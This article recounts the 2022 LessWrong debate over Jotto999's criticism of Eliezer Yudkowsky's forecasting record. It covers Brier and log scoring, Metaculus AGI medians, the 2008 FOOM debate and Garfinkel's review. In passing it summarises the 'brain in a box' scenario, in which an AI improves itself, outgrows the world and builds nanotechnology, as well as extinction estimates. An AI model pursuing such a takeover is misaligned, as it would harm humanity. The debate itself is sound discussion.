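# Jotto999's 2022 challenge to Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasting claims and the debate over scoring AI forecasters

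## The post, the remarks it criticised and the record it asked for

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has warned since the early 2000s that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, could destroy humanity. He founded LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about that danger takes place. On 20 May 2022, a pseudonymous member of the forum, Jotto999 (2022), accused him in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* of trading on a reputation for prediction that nobody could check. The post drew 112 comments. The commenters soon moved beyond Yudkowsky to argue about what anyone should have to show before others believe their predictions of when AI will arrive.

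Jotto999 had forecast on 1,114 questions on Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities or date ranges for future events, and did not claim to be especially good at forecasting. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event happened, and forecasters receive a score once it resolves. The site also publishes a community median for each question, which is the middle value of all current forecasts. The other main figure is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. In late 2021 he and Yudkowsky had argued at length about how abruptly AI would transform the world, and the post included part of that exchange.

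### How forecasters keep score

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to "yes", and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the Brier score is (p − y)², averaged over questions, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the difference between two forecasters' scores is in bits.

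Suppose two people forecast whether a bridge will open by June, one at 70% and the other at 90%. If it opens by then, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.01, and the bolder forecaster leads by 0.36 bits on the logarithmic score. If it doesn't, their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.81, and the cautious forecaster leads by 1.58 bits. If 70% of such bridges open on time, the cautious forecaster does better by about 0.22 bits a bridge on average, but still scores worse on seven bridges out of ten. It therefore takes a fair number of bridges to tell which forecaster is better.

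Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% should happen. Good calibration alone is a modest achievement. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who is more likely to win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but more useful.

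A low average Brier score may just reflect easy questions. Someone who knows only how often such events happen can expect a score of 0.25 on a coin toss and 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance. Scores are therefore most informative when compared with other people's scores on the same questions. Jotto999 proposed roughly this in the comments, suggesting that a person's log score be compared with the community's on each question, as of the time the person made the forecast.

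### What Yudkowsky had said

The post quotes two remarks about Metaculus from spring 2022. On 18 April, after forecasters there had moved their date for a weak form of AGI about five years earlier, Yudkowsky wrote that a slightly better Bayesian spends a lifetime watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that the better Bayesian had jumped to six years before. He also asked whether a Metaculus forecast of what this same forecast would look like in three more years would be any saner.

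The jibe depends on probability theory. A Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, cannot expect their own estimate to drift in a known direction, because they would already have adjusted it. Their estimate should wander unpredictably, and Yudkowsky claimed that sort of "random epistemic walk" for himself. But predictable drift in *other* people's estimates need not be a mistake on their part. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What's BLUF?* points out that this is the trend one should see if people may start with different beliefs. Anyone who already favours an early date will expect everybody else to move towards it as the evidence arrives. The drift doesn't show whether the early date was reasonable.

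Zack Davis, a LessWrong commenter, read the "6 years" more charitably. He took it to mean that Yudkowsky had concluded deep learning really worked from AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, while Metaculus forecasters needed the systems of 2022 to conclude the same. Davis still found the sneering "infuriating" without a specific record, and he upvoted the post.

The other remark came on 12 May, when DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and hold a basic conversation. The community date again jumped earlier. Yudkowsky said he had not updated, and wondered "what strange inputs other people require instead of the empty string" (no input at all) to reach conclusions they could have worked out earlier.

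David Johnston, one of the forecasters who had updated, replied under the post. His forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 in response to the Gato news. His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, as the question required, and Gato combined them. So a large update on Gato could be a sensible response to the resolution criteria, whatever it implied about the forecaster's view of AI in general, which was Yudkowsky's subject.

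The third remark is older, from late 2021. Christiano had offered to bet Yudkowsky about the course of AI, and Yudkowsky answered with a list of things he thought he had got right. He claimed to have done better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 FOOM debate about whether one small AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He also claimed that his early judgments of AGI's importance had held up better than those of early effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour) who had not got their views from him. He credited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic with bold calls that proved right. He said Christiano did not need to bet him "to start producing a track record like this" and could begin by saying what he thought was bold and predictable about the next five years.

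The people discussed in the post are the Metaculus forecasters, Hanson, the early effective altruists and Christiano. Open Philanthropy, the large grant-maker whose work on AI timelines Yudkowsky had attacked a few months earlier, is not among them. Christiano brought it up later in the comments.

### The argument

Jotto999 begins with a financial pundit who keeps saying that something bad is brewing in the markets, adds that nobody can predict when recessions come, and takes credit whenever there is a selloff. Nobody should call this a forecasting record. A pundit who wants a forecaster's prestige has to register forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people will agree on whether the event happened, and include probabilities so that others can check calibration. The pundit also has to make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

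By that standard, the list Yudkowsky gave Christiano is a set of opinions formed after the event. Jotto999 likened it to the pundit saying he had called the recession. Jotto999 does credit Yudkowsky with making actual bets, one with the economist Bryan Caplan and one with Christiano. Jotto999 added the Christiano bet to the post after a commenter, Garrett Baker, complained that it was missing.

Jotto999 also argued that Yudkowsky was being unfair. Metaculus forecasters publish predictions that anyone can check, but Yudkowsky mocked theirs without posting his own, so nobody could compare the two. Jotto999 rejected the excuse that forecasting takes time, replying that Yudkowsky was the one claiming to be more accurate, in the field he calls the most important of the era, and that he already seemed to follow the news. Jotto999 said he could just drag the sliders on the question page and press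 submit. In the comments, Jotto999 asked for less, saying that even a confidence interval posted on another site would be a huge improvement.

Jotto999 had been harsher on Twitter than in the post. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted tweets saying that Yudkowsky should put forecasts on Metaculus, and that if he then turned out to be mediocre, he had been "conning people". Bensinger thought it was fair to ask for a recorded prediction but far too extreme to call someone a con artist for not having one. Jotto999 replied that the point was only that the forecasts should be scorable. The post makes the same demand, which is much easier to defend than the accusation in the tweets.

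The debate covered whether important claims about AI can be turned into scorable questions. Some effective altruists had told Jotto999 that AGI would be too dramatic to leave any doubt about whether it had arrived. Jotto999 replied in the post that even Metaculus's AGI question had been too ambiguous to resolve until Matthew Barnett proposed fixes, and that most talk about AI dates is far vaguer than that question ever was. Donald Hobson commented that somebody who said in 1970 that future progress would be in computers and not rockets was clearly right, but that it's very hard to turn the remark into one objective prediction, even now. Jotto999 suggested a set of questions comparing computing's share of the economy with rocketry's, the number of people who own a computer with the number who have flown in a rocket, and the fall in the price of computation with the fall in the price of lifting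 a kilogram into space. This seems the right answer to Hobson, though Jotto999 admitted that it is laborious and that people had struggled for years to write good questions about AI.

The four requirements can impose rigour on claims about what AI will do by a given year, but they do little for the claim Yudkowsky cares about most, which concerns human extinction. In the comments, Jotto999 wrote that Yudkowsky's pessimism overstated the odds of extinction by a factor of about 1,000, roughly the difference between a 10% and a 99% probability, and based this on what forecasters with good scores tend to say. Another commenter, MondSemmel, asked what evidence there was that people with good calibration elsewhere are any good at predicting extinction, given that no one would be alive afterwards to calculate a Brier score. Jotto999 had no scored extinction questions to cite.

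### Why he would not name a year

Yudkowsky had explained his reasoning the previous December in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". It is a dialogue between himself and imagined opponents, and its main target is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network on the scale of a human brain, and when that much would become affordable. Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

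Yudkowsky objects that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would need at any given level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. As a warning, he cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 put the human brain at about 10 trillion operations a second, projected that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, and expected strong AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with them. In Yudkowsky's view, Cotra had replaced one irrelevant biological quantity with another, and adding wide probability ranges could not fix that. He also noted an old joke that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years away, and that Cotra's 2020 report had arrived at about 2050.

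Jotto999 quotes a passage from late in the dialogue, where a character called Humbali asks whether Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Open Philanthropy does. Yudkowsky replies that naming particular years is "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and that probabilities put into words might be stupider than the intuitions behind them. He also worries that AGI dates are bad for people's mental health, and that others may have weaker defences than he does. He then concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal a median "well before 2050".

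He had some reason for caution, since he recalls in the same essay that in 1999, as a teenager, he named 2020 as the most realistic date for a runaway AI. Declining to give a year is reasonable if nobody can time AGI until perhaps two years beforehand, but he also writes that from his own model Open Philanthropy's dates "happen to be too long", which is a claim about timing. He even asks people whose models produce a date to offer bold predictions about the nearer future, which is close to what Jotto999 would later ask of him.

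A commenter called adamShimi defended the refusal, arguing that Yudkowsky thinks there is too little evidence for a precise prediction. Jotto999 replied that a very uncertain person simply gives a wider distribution. adamShimi answered that some states of belief support only qualitative conclusions, and that forcing a precise forecast from them is like picking one of an equation's many solutions and calling it *the* solution. Jotto999 has the stronger argument here. Yudkowsky's own phrase already commits him to better than even odds of AGI by 2050, without naming the year it will arrive, so he could evidently give such a forecast. It is only one forecast, though, and it could take 28 years to resolve.

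Later evidence has supported Yudkowsky's view that the date in Cotra's report was too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He also finds that the report's assumptions mostly held up where contemporaries challenged them. A person can be right that a date is too late but wrong about why, and a score based on the date alone would not show this.

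Jotto999 answered the stated reasons one at a time. Yudkowsky had been telling people for years that they were doomed, which seemed to Jotto999 inconsistent with a concern for their mental health. If Yudkowsky had spotted a threat to the world, a transparent and level-headed assessment would serve people better. As for clumsy probabilities, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, found that people get better at estimating them with practice, and Jotto999 doubted that anyone could learn that their intuitions were good without testing them. Jotto999 also argued that expertise in the subject gives forecasters only a small advantage.

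Jotto999 also responded to the objection that short-range questions can't reveal long-range judgment. Jotto999 imagined two groups, one well calibrated on three-year AI questions and one not. Both might do no better than chance over thirty years, but if either did better, it would more likely be the calibrated group. This is a reason to favour the calibrated group when there is no better evidence, but Jotto999 cited no data on how far short-range forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions.

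The commenters were more interested in a reason for avoiding public dates that Yudkowsky had not given. One of them, lc, argued that naming a date is lose-lose for anyone known for AI safety. Credit for a correct date would be worthless because everyone would be dead. If the date was wrong, people who never make predictions would use it to portray Yudkowsky as a kook, the public would stop listening, and AGI would arrive five years later. Another, swarriner, disagreed, arguing that Yudkowsky's name was already synonymous with AI doom, so everything he said carried the same risk and vagueness about dates would hardly protect him. In swarriner's view, someone whose reputation rests on intellectual transparency should also want people to find the faults in his model.

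Adam B added that a concrete date might also spur people to work on the problem, which could make the forecast less accurate, but that this would matter little if it helped. lc's argument explains why a prudent advocate might avoid naming a year. It doesn't justify mocking people who do name one, and lc didn't claim that it did. Elsewhere in the thread, lc was irritated that Yudkowsky criticised Metaculus forecasters without having an active account, and suspected that he feared a public score more than losing a thousand dollars.

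### Had he claimed a record at all?

The post originally said that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" a great forecasting track record. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who also makes forecasts, called this an unfair exaggeration. The opening lines had made him expect a tweet in which Yudkowsky said as much, and he was ready to laugh at it, but he found the actual quotations much more reasonable. Asked whether Yudkowsky claims to be better than most Metaculus predictors, Kokotajlo said yes, but that this was different from claiming a better *record*, which Yudkowsky would have to be delusional to do. Kokotajlo likewise thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, though he didn't have much of a record either. He also thought Yudkowsky was being rude and obnoxious. Jotto999 accepted the point about wording, struck out "claimed" and wrote "implied".

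Bensinger wanted to narrow the claim further. He argued that Yudkowsky had said only that Metaculus was wrong about one unusually difficult question, which is an ordinary thing to think and requires no special ability. Christiano disagreed. He had been on the receiving end of a long thread in which Yudkowsky said that the sort of person persuaded by Christiano's arguments is the sort who "gets caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo and GPT-3. In discussing Open Philanthropy, Christiano also cited *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which calls a method "the trick that never works". He took this to mean that the method has a worse record than Yudkowsky's own, and thought that anyone making such a claim should name a method that works better and be willing to test the two against each other. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky had said "not once but many times" that he predicts better than other people,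 and had offered this as a reason to dismiss their arguments.

The texts mostly support Christiano. In the essay, Yudkowsky writes that he had noticed by age sixteen that AGI would matter, years before others did. He also writes that he still sees himself as walking alone and will let people know if he comes to regard them as his epistemic peers. Bensinger's narrow reading fits the two remarks about Metaculus reasonably well, but it doesn't fit these statements or the reply to Christiano. That reply is also a problem for Kokotajlo's position, because in it Yudkowsky uses the words "track record" for a list that begins with his own successes. He therefore did claim a track record in the loose sense of having been right about some large matters when others were wrong. He never claimed the kind that Metaculus keeps, and "implied" is about the strongest word the quotations support.

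Hardly anyone in the argument had that kind of record, as Davidmanheim pointed out when he reviewed the post the following year. He thought the post was important and said he often referred back to it, because people almost never base their confidence in predictions on calibration data, even on LessWrong. But he also thought it focused far too much on Yudkowsky.

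## Yudkowsky's reply and predictions implied in words

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Jotto999 had overlooked a prediction Yudkowsky had already made. He did not defend his refusal to name a date. On 18 April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three more years. He wrote that this question "implicitly predicts" that the forecast would move again within three years, and that his 12 May remark was about the forecast moving by as much again, in the same direction, a month later. He admitted that it was "not a good look" to have understated his position by so much, especially after making the same mistake a few times before. Still, he claimed to have made "a successful advance prediction", though about a forecast rather than AI itself, and he scolded Jotto999 for leaving it out while calling his remarks dunks.

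If he is right, people can earn forecasting credit from ordinary remarks, without ever stating a probability.

### The replies

Eli Tyre's reply got more votes than Yudkowsky's comment, 83 to 35. Tyre asked what would have happened if the forecast had not changed for three years. Yudkowsky could have said that he was "merely voicing a question", but more likely he and everyone else would have forgotten the tweet. The remark could therefore win him credit with little risk of losing any. Tyre complained only that Yudkowsky had not addressed the post's main objection, and took no position on whether such remarks should count towards a record.

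Yudkowsky had once made much the same point in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It describes Spee, a confessor to accused witches, who saw that the accusers treated any behaviour as proof. If a woman fled, they said this proved her guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. Anyone who followed a single case would see only one of these arguments, which is why, Yudkowsky wrote, scientists write down their experimental predictions in advance.

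Jotto999 thought the remarks sounded like promising evidence of forecasting ability but were far too easy to cherry-pick or redefine. Nobody knew what distribution Yudkowsky had in mind, only that the community's forecast had moved toward his view. Jotto999 also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that he had understated his position compared with "what the reality turns out to be". The reality here is the date when such a system arrives, and so far only other forecasters' predictions had changed.

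The commenter artifex granted that Yudkowsky had made the prediction but asked whether it was a hard one. For Metaculus's more demanding question, about full AGI, artifex gave an 80% chance that the median would fall by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would rise by five years in the same period. Both soon happened: the median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 when artifex wrote again. artifex argued that most Metaculus forecasters would have made the same prediction as Yudkowsky, so his was not even slightly impressive.

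The weak-AGI question that Yudkowsky was mocking had been just as volatile. In a comment on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a forum post from the week before Yudkowsky's first remark, Greg Colbourn noted that the median had been 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021. If 80% was about right for this question too, someone who was certain of another five-year fall would have beaten artifex by only 0.32 bits when it came, less than the bolder forecaster gained from a single bridge in the earlier example.

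The speed of the second move was more surprising, but Yudkowsky had mentioned three years, not one month. The size of the move is also a little uncertain. New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post updated with new readings, lists the median as January 2032 on 21 April and January 2029 on 19 June, a difference of three years rather than five, though the median may have swung further in between.

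### When a forecast should drift

The theory behind Yudkowsky's complaint is sound. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

The probability a person holds now must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

The same goes for an average date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive in either 2030 or 2050, with a 50% chance of each, so the mean is 2040. Upcoming news is equally likely to shift the odds to 80/20 or 20/80. The mean will then be either 2034 or 2046, which average to 2040. The forecaster knows that the estimate will move but not in which direction.

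However, the rule applies only to the average move, and the most likely move can still be predictable. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* imagined rolling a ten-sided die once a day and asking whether a zero would come up within ten days. The correct probability starts at about 65% and falls to 61%, 57% and then 52% after successive days without a zero. If a zero appears, it jumps to 100%. The forecast has a 90% chance of falling on any given day, yet nobody could improve on it by lowering it early.

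Metaculus publishes a median, and the rule need not hold for medians. Suppose a forecaster gives 2030 a 40% chance and 2050 a 60% chance, so the median is 2050. Coming news is equally likely to raise the chance of 2030 to 55% or cut it to 25%. These average 40%, so the probabilities are coherent, and the mean moves from 2042 to either 2039 or 2045. But the median either drops to 2030 or stays at 2050, so the forecaster knows in advance that it can only move earlier.

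In this example, a 15-point change in probability moved the median by twenty years. Real forecasts are smoother, but a wide distribution has the same weakness. According to a comment under *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, the full-AGI question had a median of 2045 and a lower quartile of 2032 on 20 April 2022. A quarter of the probability fell within those thirteen years, so moving about ten percentage points from after the median to before it would bring the median forward by roughly five years.

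In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander linked the April drop in the median to three releases: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper on training models more efficiently. None seemed bigger to him than GPT-3, and he found it weird that they had cut the remaining time in half. A large jump in the median may reflect only a modest change of opinion, which would help explain the drop.

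The fall in the median may also reflect a change in who is forecasting. Basil Halperin pointed out under Leong's post that the number of forecasters on the question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If the newcomers already expected AGI early, the median could fall without anyone changing their mind. Alexander also worried that many AI forecasters on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. He didn't know whether that had moved the forecast, but if it had, Yudkowsky was partly predicting the effect of his own writing.

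None of this rules out slow updating, which is common. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested for it in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by checking whether a rise in the forecast one day tended to be followed by another the next. Instead, forecasts that had risen tended to fall back. The questions with the most forecasters did show slight momentum from one day to the next, but not over two days. This is reassuring about Metaculus in general, though a test over days can't detect a community that takes six years to accept an argument. Alexander had earlier been suspicious of forecasts that kept moving in one direction, but in *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) he accepted a rebuttal by Gregory Lewis. He listed his suspicion as a mistake and judged that Metaculus was probably not slow to update.

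Yudkowsky therefore can't show that the forecasters were irrational from the direction of their updates alone. He needs the narrower claim that they should have expected the news of spring 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this about Gato, saying that it only combined components published over the previous few years and that Metaculus should have updated earlier. David Johnston doubted that anyone would bother to combine them, which answers the argument for Gato but not for the earlier drop in April.

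Zack Davis interpreted Yudkowsky as having updated on deep learning after AlphaGo in 2016, which would explain why he was unmoved. But without a date or a probability from 2016, nobody can measure how far ahead he was. Another commenter, adamShimi, thought one could test whether forecasts end up trailing what Yudkowsky had said ten years earlier. Jotto999 replied that this works only if one accepts forecasts that leave a lot of room for interpretation. MondSemmel suggested that Yudkowsky was simply trying to be a good Bayesian, while Jotto999 wanted good "Metaculeans". Jotto999 asked how anyone could tell that they were being a good Bayesian without keeping score.

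### How much a remark is worth

Rob Bensinger offered the most careful defence of counting such remarks. He agreed that Yudkowsky shouldn't get much public credit for saying that the Metaculus date was too late, since he hadn't said so clearly before the first update and hadn't said how much too late. But Bensinger thought the information still had some value. Yudkowsky had written in December 2021 that his median seemed to be well before 2050, and by Bensinger's account Metaculus had since moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger found it much harder to say what this showed without a full distribution from Yudkowsky, so he made a smaller update, and he said that nearly everything he knew was built out of small updates like that.

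Some invented numbers show how small the update should be. Suppose the forecast had an 80% chance of moving earlier if Yudkowsky understood AI better than the Metaculus crowd, and a 60% chance if he didn't. Someone who thought it 50% likely that he understood AI better should raise that to 57% after seeing the forecast move earlier. Bensinger is right that this shift isn't zero, and it would be a mistake to learn nothing from unscored remarks, but the shift is far too small to justify sneering at the people on the other side. It also depends on the remark being a fair sample of what Yudkowsky had said, which Jotto999 doubted.

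Bensinger also passed on five points that Elizabeth van Nostrand had made in a private chat, asking whether everyone could accept them:

1. Narrow, precise forecasting of the kind found on prediction markets is only one form of prediction.
2. It works for only a small subset of problems, and often not for the most important ones.
3. It is much harder to fake than the other kinds, and people who make vague predictions and then take credit for whatever happens get credit they haven't earned.
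4. A person can have valuable models of the world without being good at narrow predictions. Her example was Nassim Taleb's idea of black swans, which she found useful, though it annoyed her that the media credit Taleb whenever something unexpected happens.
5. A model can be true and still not predict narrowly enough to be valuable. Someone may know that a stock is overpriced, but can hardly profit from this without knowing when the price will correct.

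Bensinger endorsed all five points. They are sensible, and they allow that Yudkowsky could be right about AI without ever having entered a forecast. They are less helpful with the remarks that started the argument. Under the second point, people needn't use narrow forecasting where the problem doesn't suit it, but Yudkowsky had chosen to criticise a narrow forecast on a page where he could have entered his own. The fifth describes his position rather well, since he thought the dates were too late but wouldn't say by how much.

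### What the forecast did next

A Metaculus user called Anthony opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. To qualify, a single system must be able to pass a form of Turing test and do several other tasks. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the other tasks include solving the maths section of the SAT from pictures and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median has moved as follows.

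| Date of reading | Community median | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | Leong |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | New Savanna |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | New Savanna |
| 2023 | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | Metaculus |
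| June 2026 | June 2028 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | Metaculus |

Three years after Yudkowsky asked his question in April 2022, the median forecast had moved about six years earlier, so the prediction he says he implied came true. The median never returned to the 2040s in these later readings, as it might have if the change were only volatility. If Yudkowsky thought those dates were silly, the forecasters came to agree with him.

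But nearly all of the move happened in 2022. After December 2022 the median swung to January 2026 and then to June 2028, and the latest is within two months of where it was that December. A steady date still reflects some good news about AI progress, because each month without a qualifying system should push the date a little later. Over that period the expected wait shrank from almost five years to about one. Even so, anyone who treated the direction as predictable after 2022 would have done badly. A reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 post, fitted a straight line to the full-AGI forecasts, found them falling by 5.5 years per year, and extrapolated to AGI on 9 October 2025. Using only the forecasts since the start of 2022 gave 31 October 2023. In the second half of 2026 the median on the full-AGI question was November 2030.

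Other forecasters have changed direction too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that in 2023 and 2024, most of the people it tracks moved their AGI dates earlier. From 2025 to 2026, several moved their dates later, but everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

The weak-AGI question is still open, with the middle half of the probability running from September 2026 to November 2029. This doesn't show that AI still can't do the tasks, since part of what remains is deciding whether a system has met the resolution criteria. Ryan Carey warned under Leong's post in April 2022 that the tasks were already almost solved. The Turing test in the criteria refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. Metaculus resolved its question about that medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for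 an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous" when it closed in March 2025.

Even if the question resolved unambiguously in 2027, the result would do little to show whether Yudkowsky had forecast better than the forecasters he mocked. It would count heavily against their October 2021 median of 2047, but that median had already moved to 2033 by the day of his first remark. The only date he had given, "well before 2050", fits 2033 about as well as it fits 2027.

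## Past arguments judged in hindsight

Most of the record Yudkowsky claimed was much older than his tweets about Metaculus. He told Christiano that he "came off better" than Robin Hanson in the 2008 FOOM debate. People who compared the arguments from that debate with later events disagreed about who had done better.

### Who won the FOOM debate

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes Yudkowsky's scenario of "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team of programmers has some deep insights and, in a basement, writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI then improves so fast that it soon outgrows the rest of the world. Robin Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", meaning the knowledge a system has. He expected progress to come from many contributors building many specialised parts.

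In the comments under Jotto999's post, Christiano reviewed Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how optimistic to be about AI progress, and had done unusually well in expecting general methods to beat engineering tailored to each domain. He was scathing about Hanson's timeline of about 300 years, which Hanson had reached by asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human-level performance in twenty years. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, put progress on analogical reasoning at 5%, which would leave another 380 years at a steady pace. Christiano gave OpenAI's 2022 model ten puzzles of the kind she uses, and it got nine right.

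But Christiano also thought Yudkowsky looked bad on some important claims. AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, and the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less probable than it had in 2008. Performance depended mostly on scale and engineering, so a clever group was unlikely to find a far more efficient method that everyone else had missed. Yudkowsky had also argued that a dull person is much closer in intelligence to Einstein than to a chimpanzee, which suggests that AI would pass quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance. In 2022, Christiano thought this was "faring poorly across domains", but AI has since improved so quickly at mathematics that his objection looks weaker.

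Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that Hanson came out ahead on these points. He added that people who had extrapolated from the brain's computing power had done much better than Yudkowsky, who had dismissed their method. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky did not clearly have the upper hand in the debate, but that Yudkowsky's 2008 views were better than Hanson's on the whole.

Zack Davis gave the clearest example of Hanson being wrong. CYC was a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form computers could use. Hanson predicted that AI would be able to use CYC well before it could use ordinary human writing, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Large language models learn from ordinary writing, so the first prediction failed. Davis still didn't think judging old arguments in hindsight amounts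 to a forecasting record. He wrote that someone who can rationalise a view won't find it much harder to rationalise why the view was "less surprised" by events than its rival.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the small-team scenario. He estimated that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released the language model GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at GPT-3, and guessed that nine of the best could have worked 80% as fast as all 30. In his experience, software teams of ten often outperform teams of a thousand. Christiano replied that GPT-2 was very far from taking over the world. He thought Hanson's story was closer than Yudkowsky's to that of a startup that begins with ten people, sells its tools and grows large before it builds its most impressive systems.

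Ten months later, Davis counted almost 300 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka agreed that this was "definitely counterevidence" and said he had moved away from his hypothesis more generally. He still expected many small groups to be less than a year behind the leaders, and thought AI coding tools might soon let a well-organised team destroy a large incumbent.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had predicted. Christiano said the question was now whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion, his shorthand for "as big as the world". Habryka didn't expect a company that size before humanity went extinct, since an AI could kill nearly everyone without first producing much. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky had explicitly described an AI that out-researches the rest of the world, develops nanotechnology and then builds more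 than everyone else put together. The scenario Habryka found likely differs somewhat from the one Yudkowsky described in 2008.

Developments since then have mostly gone against the basement scenario. In 2026 the leading models come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. These companies use AI heavily in their own research, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's idea of AI improving AI, but they also sell much the same tools to everyone else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, still defended the small-project scenario in his 2025 series *Foom & Doom*. He expects a more brain-like kind of AI to replace language models. He thinks it would need much less computing power, and only a little more research to go from unimpressive to superhuman. If Byrnes is right, the size of today's projects is poor evidence about who will build this kind of AI. Nobody has built it yet,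 so Yudkowsky can't count the scenario as a successful prediction.

Jotto999 disagreed with Hanson on more points than with Yudkowsky, but said that as a forecasting question the debate "absolutely resolves as 'ambiguous'". Neither man had defined AGI or said how much progress would count in his favour, so Yudkowsky could claim any impressive development as a point for him. This seems right about the debate as a whole, but it is too harsh on particular claims, such as the one about CYC. Saying that Yudkowsky "came off better" is defensible if the importance of AI and the power of general methods count for most. But the debate was mainly about the small project, and events have so far favoured Hanson on that question.

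### Garfinkel's review

Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published his review on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2022. He wrote most of it after Yudkowsky's April essay on "death with dignity", which treated human extinction from AI as nearly certain. Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, and he worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's estimate out of respect for him.

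He called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also gave himself about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something. Cherry-picking is normally bad, but he hoped it was fair when the subject is already highly respected and often points to his own successes.

Garfinkel's clearest examples come from early in Yudkowsky's career. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to destroy humanity by default, and hoped that superintelligent AI would come first. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build smarter-than-human AI between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute also planned a programming language called Flare for this work, and promised it would solve problems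 that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel knew of no important later work that built on any of this, though he admitted he had only skimmed some of the technical papers.

The other cases depend on arguments that people still dispute. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had been far too confident in the basement scenario, given how much computing power and data AI turned out to need. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, with a probability of doom around 50%, although they relied on a very sudden takeoff that many researchers later doubted. Another example was Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments". He started from a theorem that any agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity, and concluded that advanced AI will pursue goals in dangerous ways. Garfinkel called the record "at best fairly mixed" and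 thought it showed a tendency to express dramatic views with too much confidence. He concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

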